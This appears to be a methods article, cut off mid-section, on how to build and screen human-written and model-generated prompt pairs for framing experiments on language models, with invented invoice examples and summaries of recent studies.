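# Human-Written and Model-Generated Prompts as Controls in Framing Experiments on Language Models

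## What a framing experiment measures and why the writer of the prompts matters

In a framing experiment, a researcher describes one situation in two ways and checks whether the description changes what someone does. Psychologists first ran such experiments on people. In the best known, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak that threatened 600 people. Most chose the safe response when its outcome was described as 200 people saved, but most chose the risky one when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on language models, because people ask these models for advice and let them act on their behalf, and the outcome should not depend on the choice of words.

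Somebody has to write the two descriptions. It can be a person or another language model, and the results may differ depending on which.

### Models, prompts and repeated runs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The text it starts from is called the prompt. In a chat assistant, the prompt usually consists of a system prompt, in which the developer sets the assistant's role and rules, and the message that the user types. The model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Researchers call the picking step sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how random this step is. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely continuation, while at 1.0 the same prompt can produce a different answer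 each time.

One answer per prompt is therefore weak evidence. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) likens relying on one to an old error in experimental psychology, treating a single random draw as typical and attributing chance differences to the prompt. Researchers can avoid this error by running each prompt many times and comparing proportions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, did this with three models that gave advice on matters such as treatments and investments. One version of each prompt stated the chance of success, and the other stated the matching chance of failure. Repeated answers to the same version disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to different versions disagreed in 34.3%, so chance accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between versions.

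### An example with an invoice

Suppose an assistant keeps a user's accounts and finds that a supplier has charged twice for one delivery. It can correct the error at once or leave it for the user to review. One version of the prompt contains the sentence "Leaving this error in place will cost your user $400." The other contains "Correcting this error will save your user $400." The money is the same. If the assistant corrects the error at once in 70 of 100 runs under "cost" and in 55 of 100 under "save" (invented figures), then

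framing effect = P(corrects at once | "cost") − P(corrects at once | "save") = 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15,

or 15 percentage points. The framing effect is the change in a model's behaviour that comes from describing the same situation differently. The manipulation is the difference the experimenter means to test, here a loss against a gain. The two prompts together, both by the same writer, form a variant pair, and the assistant under test is the target model.

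### What one wording can show

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave one dilemma to 82 models from 11 families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a lineage, training data or training methods. In the dilemma, everyone alive must vote for option A or option B. A voters always survive, but B voters die if fewer than half of all people vote B. The first prompt described the stakes for the individual voter, for whom A means survival and B may mean death. The second described what happens to the group, in which the B voters die if most people pick A and everyone lives if most pick B. The two rules give the same result except in an exact tie, which the second prompt doesn't cover.

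Each model answered each prompt 20 times, for 3,280 responses in total. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses under the first description and 68.8% under the second. The size of this shift varied greatly between model families. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%, which could be due to chance.

Models that reason before answering tend to react less to framing. In Wang and Zhang's data, the share of B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% among responses with visible reasoning, and from 5.4% to 81.1% among the rest. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found a similar split. Reasoning models hardly responded to gain or loss wording, while conversational models responded more strongly than the 360 people who took the same test. But a model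 that resists framing in one experiment can still respond to it in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that hardly responded in that study, yet in the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues it changed its recommendation between the two versions in about a third of cases.

All 3,280 of Wang and Zhang's responses come from one variant pair, whose two prompts differ in more than point of view. Only the first opens with the statement that every living human must choose. The first uses "you" throughout its rules, while the second refers to "those who" chose B. Only the second puts "everyone" next to "survive". Only the first states that A is safe, which a reader of the second has to infer. Any of these differences could have affected the responses. The experiment is strong evidence about how 82 models react to these two texts, but it doesn't show how they would react to two other texts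 built on the same idea. Wang and Zhang list this dependence on wording as a limitation of the study.

The difficulty is easy to write down. For variant pair *j*, the effect that the researcher observes is

*d<sub>j</sub>* = *m* + *w<sub>j</sub>* + *e<sub>j</sub>*,

where *m* is the effect of the manipulation, *w<sub>j</sub>* is whatever the particular sentences of that pair add or take away, and *e<sub>j</sub>* is chance variation between runs. More runs shrink *e<sub>j</sub>*. They do nothing to separate *m* from *w<sub>j</sub>*, and only further pairs can do that (how to average over them is a statistical question for later).

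The invoice example has this flaw. Its "cost" sentence mentions leaving the error alone, while its "save" sentence mentions correcting it. A model might correct the invoice more often under "save" just because the word "correcting" is there. A second pair could mention the correction in both sentences: "Your user loses $400 unless you correct this" and "Your user keeps $400 if you correct this." But this pair introduces a new difference, between "unless" and "if". Every pair has some unintended difference like this, which is why it helps to use several pairs with different flaws.

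### The same manipulation in three wordings

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, measured how much this matters. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions in six African languages and kept the 1,415 cases in which a model first answered correctly. A follow-up message in English then named a wrong option, either tentatively or as the correct answer, and the researchers counted how often the model chose it. They wrote this contrast in three ways, with these results:

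| Tentative wording | Assertive wording | Extra choices of the wrong option (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: …" | "Correct answer: …" | 42.5 |
| "A possible answer is …" | "The correct answer is …" | 28.5 |
| "Consider … as the candidate answer." | "Treat … as the correct answer." | 20.1 |

The effect has the same direction for all three pairs of wordings, but a researcher who had written only the first pair would have reported an effect twice as large as one who had written only the third. The cases were identical across the three pairs and the models answered without random sampling, so neither the cases nor chance between runs can explain the difference in size.

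Smaller changes also mattered. When the follow-up included a seemingly harmless request to check the question independently, the effect of assertion rose from 20.5 to 40.2 points. In a separate test in Twi, one paraphrase of an assertive follow-up reduced how often Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2% of 48 cases.

Two things limit what we can conclude about framing. First, calling an answer correct gives the model information that calling it a candidate does not, so this is a less pure framing contrast than "cost" against "save". Second, a critic could object that the three wordings are three different manipulations, because "Correct answer:" looks like a line from an answer key, while "Treat … as the correct answer" is an instruction. The objection is fair, but the problem is worse in an experiment with only one wording, because nobody can see there that the choice of sentence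 made a difference.

The spread also appears when the outcomes are strictly identical. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, offered six models a safe option and a gamble in scenarios modelled on the outbreak problem. When the prompt contained no other information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often if the outcomes were described as losses. The researchers then compared the original sentences with two paraphrases that kept every number and the gain or loss wording. The size of the framing effect differed between versions by 7 points for the most consistent model and by 50 points for the least consistent.

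### Is the variation an artefact of scoring?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output varies across wordings that are meant to be equivalent. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. They then marked the results in two ways. The conventional way compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, or matches its text against a fixed format. In the other, a second model judges whether the answer means the same as the correct one.

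With the conventional method, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Three student annotators marked a sample by hand and mostly agreed with the judge. Their marks also show some variation that the averages hide, since 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others.

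Part of this argument carries over to experiments on behaviour. If the invoice assistant writes "I would hold off for now", a rule that searches for the word "wait" will miss it, and if one description draws more such replies than the other, the rule itself will create a framing effect. Counting the unclassified replies shows how large this effect could be. Wang and Zhang could not classify 98 replies to their first prompt and 166 to their second as A or B. Even if all 98 had been votes for B, the first figure would rise only to about 10%, still far below 68.8%.

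The rest does not carry over as well to framing experiments. A benchmark question has a correct answer, and a model that knows it will tend to give it however the question is worded. There is no such correct answer to whether a model should correct an invoice now or wait for the user. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the models answered with a single letter and every analysed run gave a valid choice, yet the effect still varied by up to 50 points between wordings. In the Twi test, the scoring program could read both answers in all 48 cases. Framing experiments therefore need several wordings as well as careful scoring.

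### Why compare two kinds of writer

The source of a variant pair is the person or model that wrote it. If the source is a model, it is also called the generator.

People write prompts slowly, and checking prompts also takes work. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, considers prompts that people write on demand more natural than generated ones, but does not use them because they are hard to obtain in quantity. Awuni and colleagues arranged two separate native-speaker reviews per language for 36 follow-up messages in African languages, and the two reviews agreed on whether a message needed revision for only 29 of them.

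Paid crowdworkers who want to maximise their hourly earnings also reuse the same patterns from one test item to the next (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*). Researchers who write their own prompts know the hypothesis, which can affect their wording. Someone who expects losses to spur action may write that an error "will cost" the user $400 and that correcting it "could save" the same sum, without noticing that only the first is stated as certain.

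Someone who knows the literature may also write prompts that resemble the famous problems in it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model showed the textbook effect, taking the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. A prompt that only resembles a famous problem is a weaker cue than the name, but it could shift the model's choices in the same direction. The researcher would then be measuring what the model has learned about framing experiments.

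Models can write prompts in large numbers. GPT-5 drafted the 288 candidate scenarios from which Zhang and colleagues chose 240, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 2,700 prompts for Chalkidis. It is less clear that models can write varied prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves in open-ended writing and also resemble one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, consider that claim unproven, partly because the original study collected no human answers for comparison, and they found that better prompting makes the output more diverse. Even so, when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the 750 replies compared time to a river, and the rest used a range of rarer images. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared human and model answers and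 found that the model answers form dense clusters while the human ones spread thinly over the same area.

In a framing experiment, 500 generated variant pairs may therefore contain only a handful of really different wordings. If most of them share a turn of phrase, the same *w* enters nearly every pair, and adding more pairs does not average it out. The target model may also respond differently to generated text than to human-written text. Gill and colleagues found that reading-comprehension items written by a model were easier for models than the human-written items they imitated. This is a reason to check whether framing effects shift too, though the result itself only concerns difficulty. The worry is greater when the generator and target model come from the same family, since they may share patterns of phrasing.

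A researcher can therefore build two sets of variant pairs, one human-written and one model-generated, and estimate the framing effect in each. The difference between the two estimates is the source interaction. A large set from a generator that was not given the hypothesis can show whether an effect depends on the expectations of a few human writers, and a human-written set can show whether it depends on the generator's style. However, the two sources are not fully independent. The generator was trained on human text, including published accounts of framing experiments, and its instructions usually come from the researcher who wrote or commissioned the human set. If those instructions pair "will cost" with "could save", the slip can end up in both sets, and comparing them will not reveal it.

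## Writing the two sets of prompts and checking that they match

Because one careless instruction can put the same slip into both sets, the researcher should settle the instructions before anyone writes a prompt. The work then goes in this order:

1. Write one brief that sets out the manipulation and everything that must stay constant.
2. Give it, unchanged, to several people who do not know the hypothesis and to several generators.
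3. Collect the variant pairs they write.
4. Screen the pairs without looking at how the target model responds to them.
5. Freeze the pairs that pass, and only then start the main run.

### The brief

For the invoice experiment, the brief could read:

> An AI assistant keeps the accounts of a small bakery. A supplier has billed one delivery twice, and the second charge is for $400. Write two versions of a message telling the assistant about this. In version A, describe the $400 as money the bakery could lose. In version B, describe the same $400 as money it could keep. Give the same facts in both, with the same certainty. Use 15 to 25 words of plain text per version, and do not suggest what the assistant should do.

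The researcher then adds the same sentence to every message: "You can correct this now or leave it for the owner to review." This leaves less text that could differ by accident between versions. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) took the same precaution in *Say It Another Way* when they tested models on a set of questions about social bias. They reworded only the background passage of each question and kept the rest of the prompt unchanged.

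The brief has to describe the manipulation, because nobody could write the pair without knowing it. It does not mention what the researcher will measure or which version is expected to lead to more corrections. Writers may still guess these things, but mixing in other tasks, such as writing a formal and a casual version of a message, makes the contrast between loss and gain less noticeable. The word "framing" should not appear, especially in the copy for the models that generate prompts, because they were trained on the literature about it.

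Models can work from instructions meant for people. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, took three codebooks that told human annotators how to sort messages from economics experiments into categories. They cut what only mattered to people in a laboratory, such as greetings, payment details and software instructions, and kept nearly everything else word for word. Four models prompted with these texts reached 82–88% agreement with the annotators. This is only indirect support for giving human and model writers the same brief, because sorting messages is a different task from writing them. A study of relevance judgments also gave people and models the same brief. Pay and deadlines can go on a separate sheet for the human writers so that the brief stays identical for both groups.

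Rules are safer than a sample pair in the brief, because examples steer writers and a sample pair would pull people and generators towards the same sentence. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, paid crowdworkers to reword sentences and collected 2,600 paraphrases under 13 conditions. Among workers who saw examples that changed only individual words, 90% of paraphrases kept the meaning, compared with 74% among workers whose examples also changed the sentence structure. The first group's paraphrases were also less varied, scoring 55 for new word sequences against the second group's 68.

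### Independent writing or a seed prompt

Instead of having writers work independently, researchers can compose one seed pair and have every writer paraphrase it. Researchers who study prompt sensitivity often do this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to paraphrase text annotation prompts under a rule against adding information. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases by hand and published them with the originals. This method suited their purpose, which was to vary the wording of a task without changing the task itself.

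It suits a comparison of sources less well, because a paraphrase inherits the seed's accidents. In the equation from the previous section, *w<sub>j</sub>* stood for whatever the particular sentences of pair *j* add to the effect. If pair *j* paraphrases a seed, this term has two parts:

*w<sub>j</sub>* = *s* + *u<sub>j</sub>*,

where *s* comes from the seed and *u<sub>j</sub>* from the paraphraser's own choices. Averaging over many paraphrases shrinks the *u<sub>j</sub>* but leaves *m* + *s*. Suppose that the seed is the first invoice pair, which mentions leaving the error in place under "cost" and correcting it under "save". Every faithful paraphrase will keep this difference, and a hundred of them will not show how much it matters. If both people and generators paraphrase this seed, *s* enters both sets, and they may agree just because they share it.

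Some seed sentences are also more likely to be paraphrased incorrectly. Two of the seeds that Jiang and colleagues used accounted for 22% of the incorrect paraphrases. One was a question about which of two courses was easier, and workers changed it to whether a particular one was easier. A person would give the same information in reply to either, but they are different questions. When workers paraphrased each other's paraphrases instead of the original, the wording became more varied and the meaning drifted further with each step.

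The drawback of writing prompts independently is that the pairs differ from each other in more ways, and each pair needs its own check. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to avoid seed sentences by showing people drawings, which produced varied descriptions that were not exactly equivalent. A list of facts, as in the brief above, is a reasonable compromise because it fixes the content without supplying the sentences. A small extra set of seed paraphrases can still help show how much the effect changes when only the wording changes.

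### Choosing the human writers

Who should write the prompts depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Ordinary users should write them for a claim about how an assistant responds to its users, and developers should write them for a claim about system prompts. The writers' knowledge of the subject also matters. In Jiang and colleagues' study, only 56% of paraphrases of sentences from a technical support channel kept the meaning. One worker turned a question about the output of `journalctl`, a Linux command, into a question about a "journalistic show". Experts on framing are less suitable because they know the hypothesis and the famous problems, so bookkeepers would be a better choice than psychologists for the invoice experiment.

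The set should not depend on one or two people. In the same study, 7% of the workers wrote a quarter of the incorrect paraphrases, while the best 30% made no mistakes. It helps to limit how many pairs each person writes and to record who wrote each pair.

A harder problem is that human writers may give the brief to a chatbot, which turns the experiment into a comparison of models with models. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones with 250 paid participants and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of participants recruited through Prolific and over 80% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from an online platform reported using a language model to help with open-ended answers. The researchers also found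 that model answers were more alike and more positive than human ones. A positive slant would be a particular problem here because it could soften the loss version and leave the gain version unchanged.

Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked, but the rate on Prolific was already low, so the drop amounts to a handful of people. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers. AI use is also hard to identify afterwards. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The signs they relied on were often subjective or impossible to verify. The survey also found that warning participants against AI may give them the idea of using it. Keystroke and paste records are better evidence than the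 style of the finished text, though Xu and Malkin did not know for certain who had used AI and could not measure how often their signs were wrong.

There is reason to forbid writers from using AI even to correct their grammar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three models edited 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. An edit that was supposed to fix only the grammar reversed the comparison, to "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and removed the "perhaps". In a framing experiment, where the manipulation may be a single verb, a change like this could ruin a pair of prompts without the writer noticing.

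The simplest policy is therefore to ban AI tools for the human-written set, explain why, and record typing and pasting with the writers' consent. A researcher who wants to study assisted writing should put it in a third set. In another part of their study, Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 participants a built-in model to use as they liked and saved every exchange. Before analysing the results, they sorted participants into light and heavy users by comparing what each person reported with the saved record.

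### Choosing the generators

If one model generates all the prompts, researchers cannot tell which features are specific to that model and which are common to models in general. Using several models is better, but they are not fully independent. The three models that edited the student essays came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, yet all three shifted the essays in a similar direction, while the students' own revisions went in many directions. Prompts from three models may therefore vary less than prompts from three people.

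Chataigner and colleagues used two generators, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, neither of which was among the nine models they tested. For each generator, the researcher should record the exact version, the date, the temperature and the full prompt. It also matters whether a generator writes each pair in a new conversation or many pairs in one, because in a shared conversation its earlier attempts remain in the context. If a generator produces several candidates for a pair, the researcher needs a rule for choosing among them. Chataigner and colleagues asked for up to five, in order of preference, and kept the first that passed their checks.

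Generators sometimes refuse. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks. It refused for 31 of 53,966 questions, which is

31 / 53,966 ≈ 0.00057, or about 0.06%.

(The paper's figure of "less than 0.0004%" is too low by a factor of more than 100. Using the total of 52,966 questions from its table hardly changes the rate.) The researchers left these questions out, and there were too few to have changed the results much.

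Refusals could cause more problems in a framing experiment. They typically occurred where a question contained explicit language or triggered the generator's safety training, so the missing items were not a random sample. An experiment on fraud or medical harm would contain many more such items. The generator might also write the gain version of a pair but refuse or tone down the loss version. The model-generated set would then lack the most serious situations while the human-written set kept them, and an effect of severity would look like an effect of the prompts' source.

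Researchers can leave items out, as Lunardi and colleagues did, provided they remove the same situation from both sets in the main comparison and report how many were lost. A second generator can also supply the missing prompts if the plan allows for it. Human text should not replace missing model-generated prompts. Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence whenever no paraphrase passed their checks, which is workable for measuring sensitivity, although it makes the differences look smaller than they are. In a comparison of sources, however, it would put one source's text into the other's set.

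### Why a similarity score is not enough

Once the pairs are in, the quickest check is to let a program compare them. Two measures are common. One is word overlap (the Jaccard index), which divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words in both together. The other uses an embedding, a list of numbers with which a model represents a text. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists **a** and **b**:

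similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. People often read a high value as "same meaning".

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) offer a good test of that reading in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They studied models that grade other models' answers, using an original prompt and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus for each grading task. For example, one prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and its paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Human annotators reviewed the paraphrases before use. The average word overlap between prompts was 0.38, and the average embedding similarity was 0.93, above a common cut-off of 0.80 for "highly similar". These scores suggest that the paraphrases changed the wording and kept the meaning, but when three people per pair rated whether the two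 prompts asked for the same task, the average was 76 out of 100. The rating and similarity scales are not interchangeable, but the raters saw differences between the tasks that the similarity score did not reveal.

The grades varied as well. When a model graded the same answers repeatedly with an unchanged prompt, its agreement with itself was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between paraphrases, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.7, and embedding similarity did not predict a pair's agreement (the correlation was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero). This is only weak evidence that similarity is uninformative, because nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, and a measure that barely varies cannot predict much. The narrow range also made similarity impractical for screening these pairs, since any cut-off would have passed all of them or none.

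In a more direct test, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a check used in a real system and meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check missed all 56 altered instructions, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity score of 0.96. This happens because the score mainly reflects how much of the wording changed, and reversing an instruction often takes one word, while a faithful rewording replaces most of the words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case, in which inserting "very well" into a long sentence about funding gave a similarity of 0.96 and negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

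The check that Frias examined did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities. Similar slips are likely in framing pairs, where one version may say "will cost" and the other "could save". Better embeddings help somewhat. With word overlap held equal, the two best of the nine set-ups he tried ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79–90% of comparisons. But a rule that combined similarity with word overlap was right 75% of the time on one set of test texts and only 53% on another from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 50%. This is a serious problem for comparing prompt sources, because a filter tuned on human-written pairs may make different mistakes on model-generated ones, and the screening would then create a difference between the sets.

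Similarity scores are still good for finding near-duplicates, which is a question about wording. Judging the meaning takes readers.

### What the readers check

The readers should not have written any of the pairs or know which source a pair came from. They should check that the two versions in each pair differ only in the manipulation, and that the pairs in the two sets are alike in everything the brief was meant to fix.

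| Property | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Meaning | For each version, two readers write down what happens if the assistant acts and what happens if it waits. The answers must match. |
| Strength | Readers rate how strongly each version suggests a loss or a gain, from 1 to 7. Compare the ratings between sets. |
| Length | Count words, within each pair and on average for each set. |
| Topic | Count the pairs per situation from each source. |
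| Register (level of formality) | Readers rate it for each version. |
| Format | A program flags headings, lists, capitals and bold type. |
| Leaked hints | Search for terms such as "framing" and "experiment". Ask readers which action the text seems to want. |

A model can do a first pass of the check, but one from the same family as the generator may miss faults that the generator introduced.

The check on meaning should catch any difference between the prompts beyond the intended one. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about moral dilemmas. One pair of prompts differed only in negation, with "They should" or "They should not" before the same action. When disagreement with "They should not" is counted as endorsement of the action, four small models endorsed it in 24% of responses to the first form and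 77% of responses to the second. The other pair put a goal first and added "even if it means they must" or "if it means they must". Endorsement reached 100% under this kind of framing, but Elkins and Chun do not attribute that figure to negation, because the prompts also introduced a goal and a condition. Even the simpler pair does not match perfectly, since someone can disagree with "They should not" and still think the action is only permissible, rather than something they should do.

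Differences in strength are easier to overlook, because a pair can have no flaws of its own and still be stronger than the pairs in the other set. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote system prompts for eight purposes, each at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague prompt might only tell the model to prioritise safety, while an explicit one listed the conditions for declining a request. Across 13 models, clearer prompts made refusals more likely without reliably making the models better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones. If generators spell out the loss and people only hint at it, the two sets may likewise produce different effects because one is more explicit.

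Whether the researcher should then adjust the sets until the ratings are equal depends on the research question. If generators tend to describe losses more strongly than people do, that is one effect of the source, and matching the ratings removes it. Matching everything leaves two sets of nearly identical sentences, so their results will agree. It seems best to enforce only what the brief fixed (facts, certainty, length and format), record strength and register, and run the analysis twice, once on all pairs that meet the brief and once on a subset with similar ratings. If a difference between the sets disappears in the subset, strength or register is a likely explanation.

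The two sets of prompts should have the same mix of topics by design, because framing effects can vary between topics. Suppose the effect is 20 points for prompts about money and zero for prompts about health, whoever writes them. If 80% of the human-written pairs and 20% of the generated pairs are about money, and the rest are about health, the average effects are 16 and 4 points, and the 12-point difference comes entirely from topic. Giving every source the same list of situations to write about prevents this.

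### Controlled paraphrases and hidden differences

Averages can hide differences in wording as well. Chataigner and colleagues developed a method called AUGMENT, in which a generator makes one specified kind of change at a time. They used five kinds:

- different prepositions ("results of the competition" becomes "results for the competition")
- synonyms ("bought" becomes "acquired")
- a switch between active and passive voice
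- a more formal style
- features of African American English

Each paraphrase had to follow the instruction, keep the meaning, and be something a real user might write. The researchers had people judge 4,452 paraphrases against these criteria, then built automatic filters to imitate the judgements. The filters did well on formal style and prepositions, with F1 scores of 91 and 90, but scored 77 on synonyms and only 54 on changes of voice. (F1 combines the share of accepted paraphrases that are good with the share of good paraphrases that are accepted, and 100 is perfect.) The human judges also often disagreed about synonyms. Their agreement corrected for chance was only about 0.2, mostly because they differed over what sounded natural. Judgements from a single reader would therefore reflect that reader's taste.

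Nine target models then received the paraphrases. On the bias questions, the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell by only 0.12% relative to the original wording, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. Differences between subjects were larger. When Gemma3-12B received paraphrases with a changed voice, its accuracy fell by 7.34% on questions about disability and rose by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. With ordinary, uncontrolled paraphrases, it fell by 3.49% and rose by 0.22%, respectively.

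Some of the swing in the voice results may come from faulty paraphrases, since fewer than half of the paraphrases that this filter accepted met the human judges' standard. The general point holds without the voice results, however, because formal style and synonyms also had opposite effects. In a framing experiment, two sets of prompts can therefore have the same average effect and still differ in every topic. Labelling each pair by situation and type of wording before the main run lets researchers check for such differences.

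### Screening and freezing

All of these checks use only the text of the prompts. They have to exclude the target model's responses, because choosing wordings by their results creates spurious effects.

Suppose a manipulation has no effect (*m* = 0), but incidental differences in wording shift the results of individual pairs up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher tries five wordings and keeps the one with the largest effect. If the shifts are normally distributed, the largest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the researcher would find an effect of 11.6 points on average. Rerunning the chosen pair would not expose the mistake, because the same wording would produce the same shift.

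Trying several wordings and keeping the one with the largest effect biases either set, but not always equally. Generating new wordings takes little effort, so a researcher might try 50 of them where a human writer would supply five. The largest of 50 lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or 22.5 points if the standard deviation is 10, compared with about 11.6 points for the largest of five. The two sets would then seem to differ by about 11 points, although neither contains a framing effect. If the researcher tries equally many wordings in both sets, both will show a similar false effect. Dropping pairs because their results look odd has the same consequences.

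Some testing is unavoidable, if only to find out whether the target model understands the task, so the remedy is to keep the material used in testing out of the main run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave models a set of harmful answers, such as reckless financial advice, and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The harmful answers they supplied appeared either as an assistant's earlier replies or as excerpts from documents. In their main experiment with a Gemini model, the assistant replies led to 30 to 32 percentage points more harmful answers than the document excerpts did.

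To test whether this depended on the prompt's layout, the researchers wrote four new pairs of templates (Markdown, XML, JSON Lines and a plain transcript) and froze them before the full run. To choose new questions, they first excluded unsuitable ones, such as those about finance or medicine, using rules fixed before any model had answered. They then used a public formula to pick five of the remaining questions from each of seven groups, so that nobody could favour questions that worked. They removed two questions that had already been used in a trial of the templates. The effect appeared with all four templates, with differences of 53 to 58 points for financial advice and 51 to 68 points for advice on extreme sports. These are larger than the original difference, but the sizes are not comparable because the new questions were chosen to bring out bad traits.

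For a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues sorted the original questions by how close they were to the harmful advice, using only the questions' text. In another test, they paired harmful texts with harmless ones that differed in length by at most two words. Both steps can be applied directly to variant pairs.

Freezing the prompts means saving their final versions, the exclusion rules and the scoring method in a dated file that nobody can change unnoticed, for example by registering it publicly. The researcher should also keep the rejected pairs, record why each was rejected, and report how many were rejected from each source. If 5% of human pairs and 40% of generated pairs fail, the remaining generated pairs no longer represent what the generator normally writes. Repeating the experiment with the unscreened sets shows how much the screening affects the results.

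### A pair that fails and its repair

Suppose that a bookkeeper and a generator have both answered the invoice brief. These examples are invented.

| | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | The flour supplier billed one delivery twice. What happens to the second charge decides whether the bakery loses $400. | The flour supplier billed one delivery twice. What happens to the second charge decides whether the bakery keeps $400. |
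| Model-generated | Urgent: the supplier has billed one delivery twice. Failing to correct this immediately will cost the bakery $400. | The supplier has billed one delivery twice. Correcting this could save the bakery around $400, subject to the owner's review. |
| Model-generated, repaired | The supplier has billed one delivery twice. Correcting this will spare the bakery a $400 loss. | The supplier has billed one delivery twice. Correcting this will bring the bakery a $400 saving. |

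The human-written pair passes. Its versions differ in one word, and neither favours an action.

The first model-generated pair passes the simple checks. Its versions have 18 and 20 words, concern the same invoice, and are in plain text. A reader who writes down the consequences in each version will quickly find the faults. The loss is certain ("will") while the saving is possible ("could"), and $400 has become "around $400". The loss version also contains "urgent" and "immediately", which encourage the assistant to act, while the gain version contains "subject to the owner's review", which encourages it to wait. If the target model corrects the invoice more often under the loss version, any of these differences could be the reason.

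When a model-generated pair fails the check, the researcher should return it to the model with a list of the rules it broke (same certainty, same amount, no suggestion of what to do) rather than repair it by hand, which would put human wording into the model-generated set. The message should not include an example of a correct answer. Human writers whose pairs fail should get the same kind of feedback and the same number of further attempts, say one. The researcher then drops any pair that still fails.

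In the repaired pair, both versions mention correcting the charge, both are worded with certainty, and both have 16 words. The pair still differs from the human-written one, which mentions no action. Mentioning the correction could make the assistant more likely to carry it out under both versions. Most of that increase would cancel out when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other, unless the assistant already corrects the invoice so often that the framing has no room to make a difference. The readers therefore mark the pair as one that names an action, and the researcher records it as repaired, so that the analysis can also be run without it.

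## Estimating the framing effect in each set

The main run can start once the pairs are frozen. The invented results below are for the double-billed invoice. Each set has eight pairs, and the model answered each version 1,000 times, for 32,000 responses in total. Under the gain versions, the model corrected the invoice immediately in about 30% of runs. The effects are in percentage points.

| Set | Framing effect of each pair | Mean | Standard deviation |
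|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 22, 5, 31, 14, 9, 27, 2, 18 | 16 | 10.4 |
| Model-generated | 24, 21, 26, 19, 23, 25, 20, 26 | 23 | 2.7 |

The average effect is 7 points larger in the model-generated set. How strongly this suggests a difference between the sources depends on whether the researcher treats responses or pairs as independent observations.

### Counting responses and counting pairs

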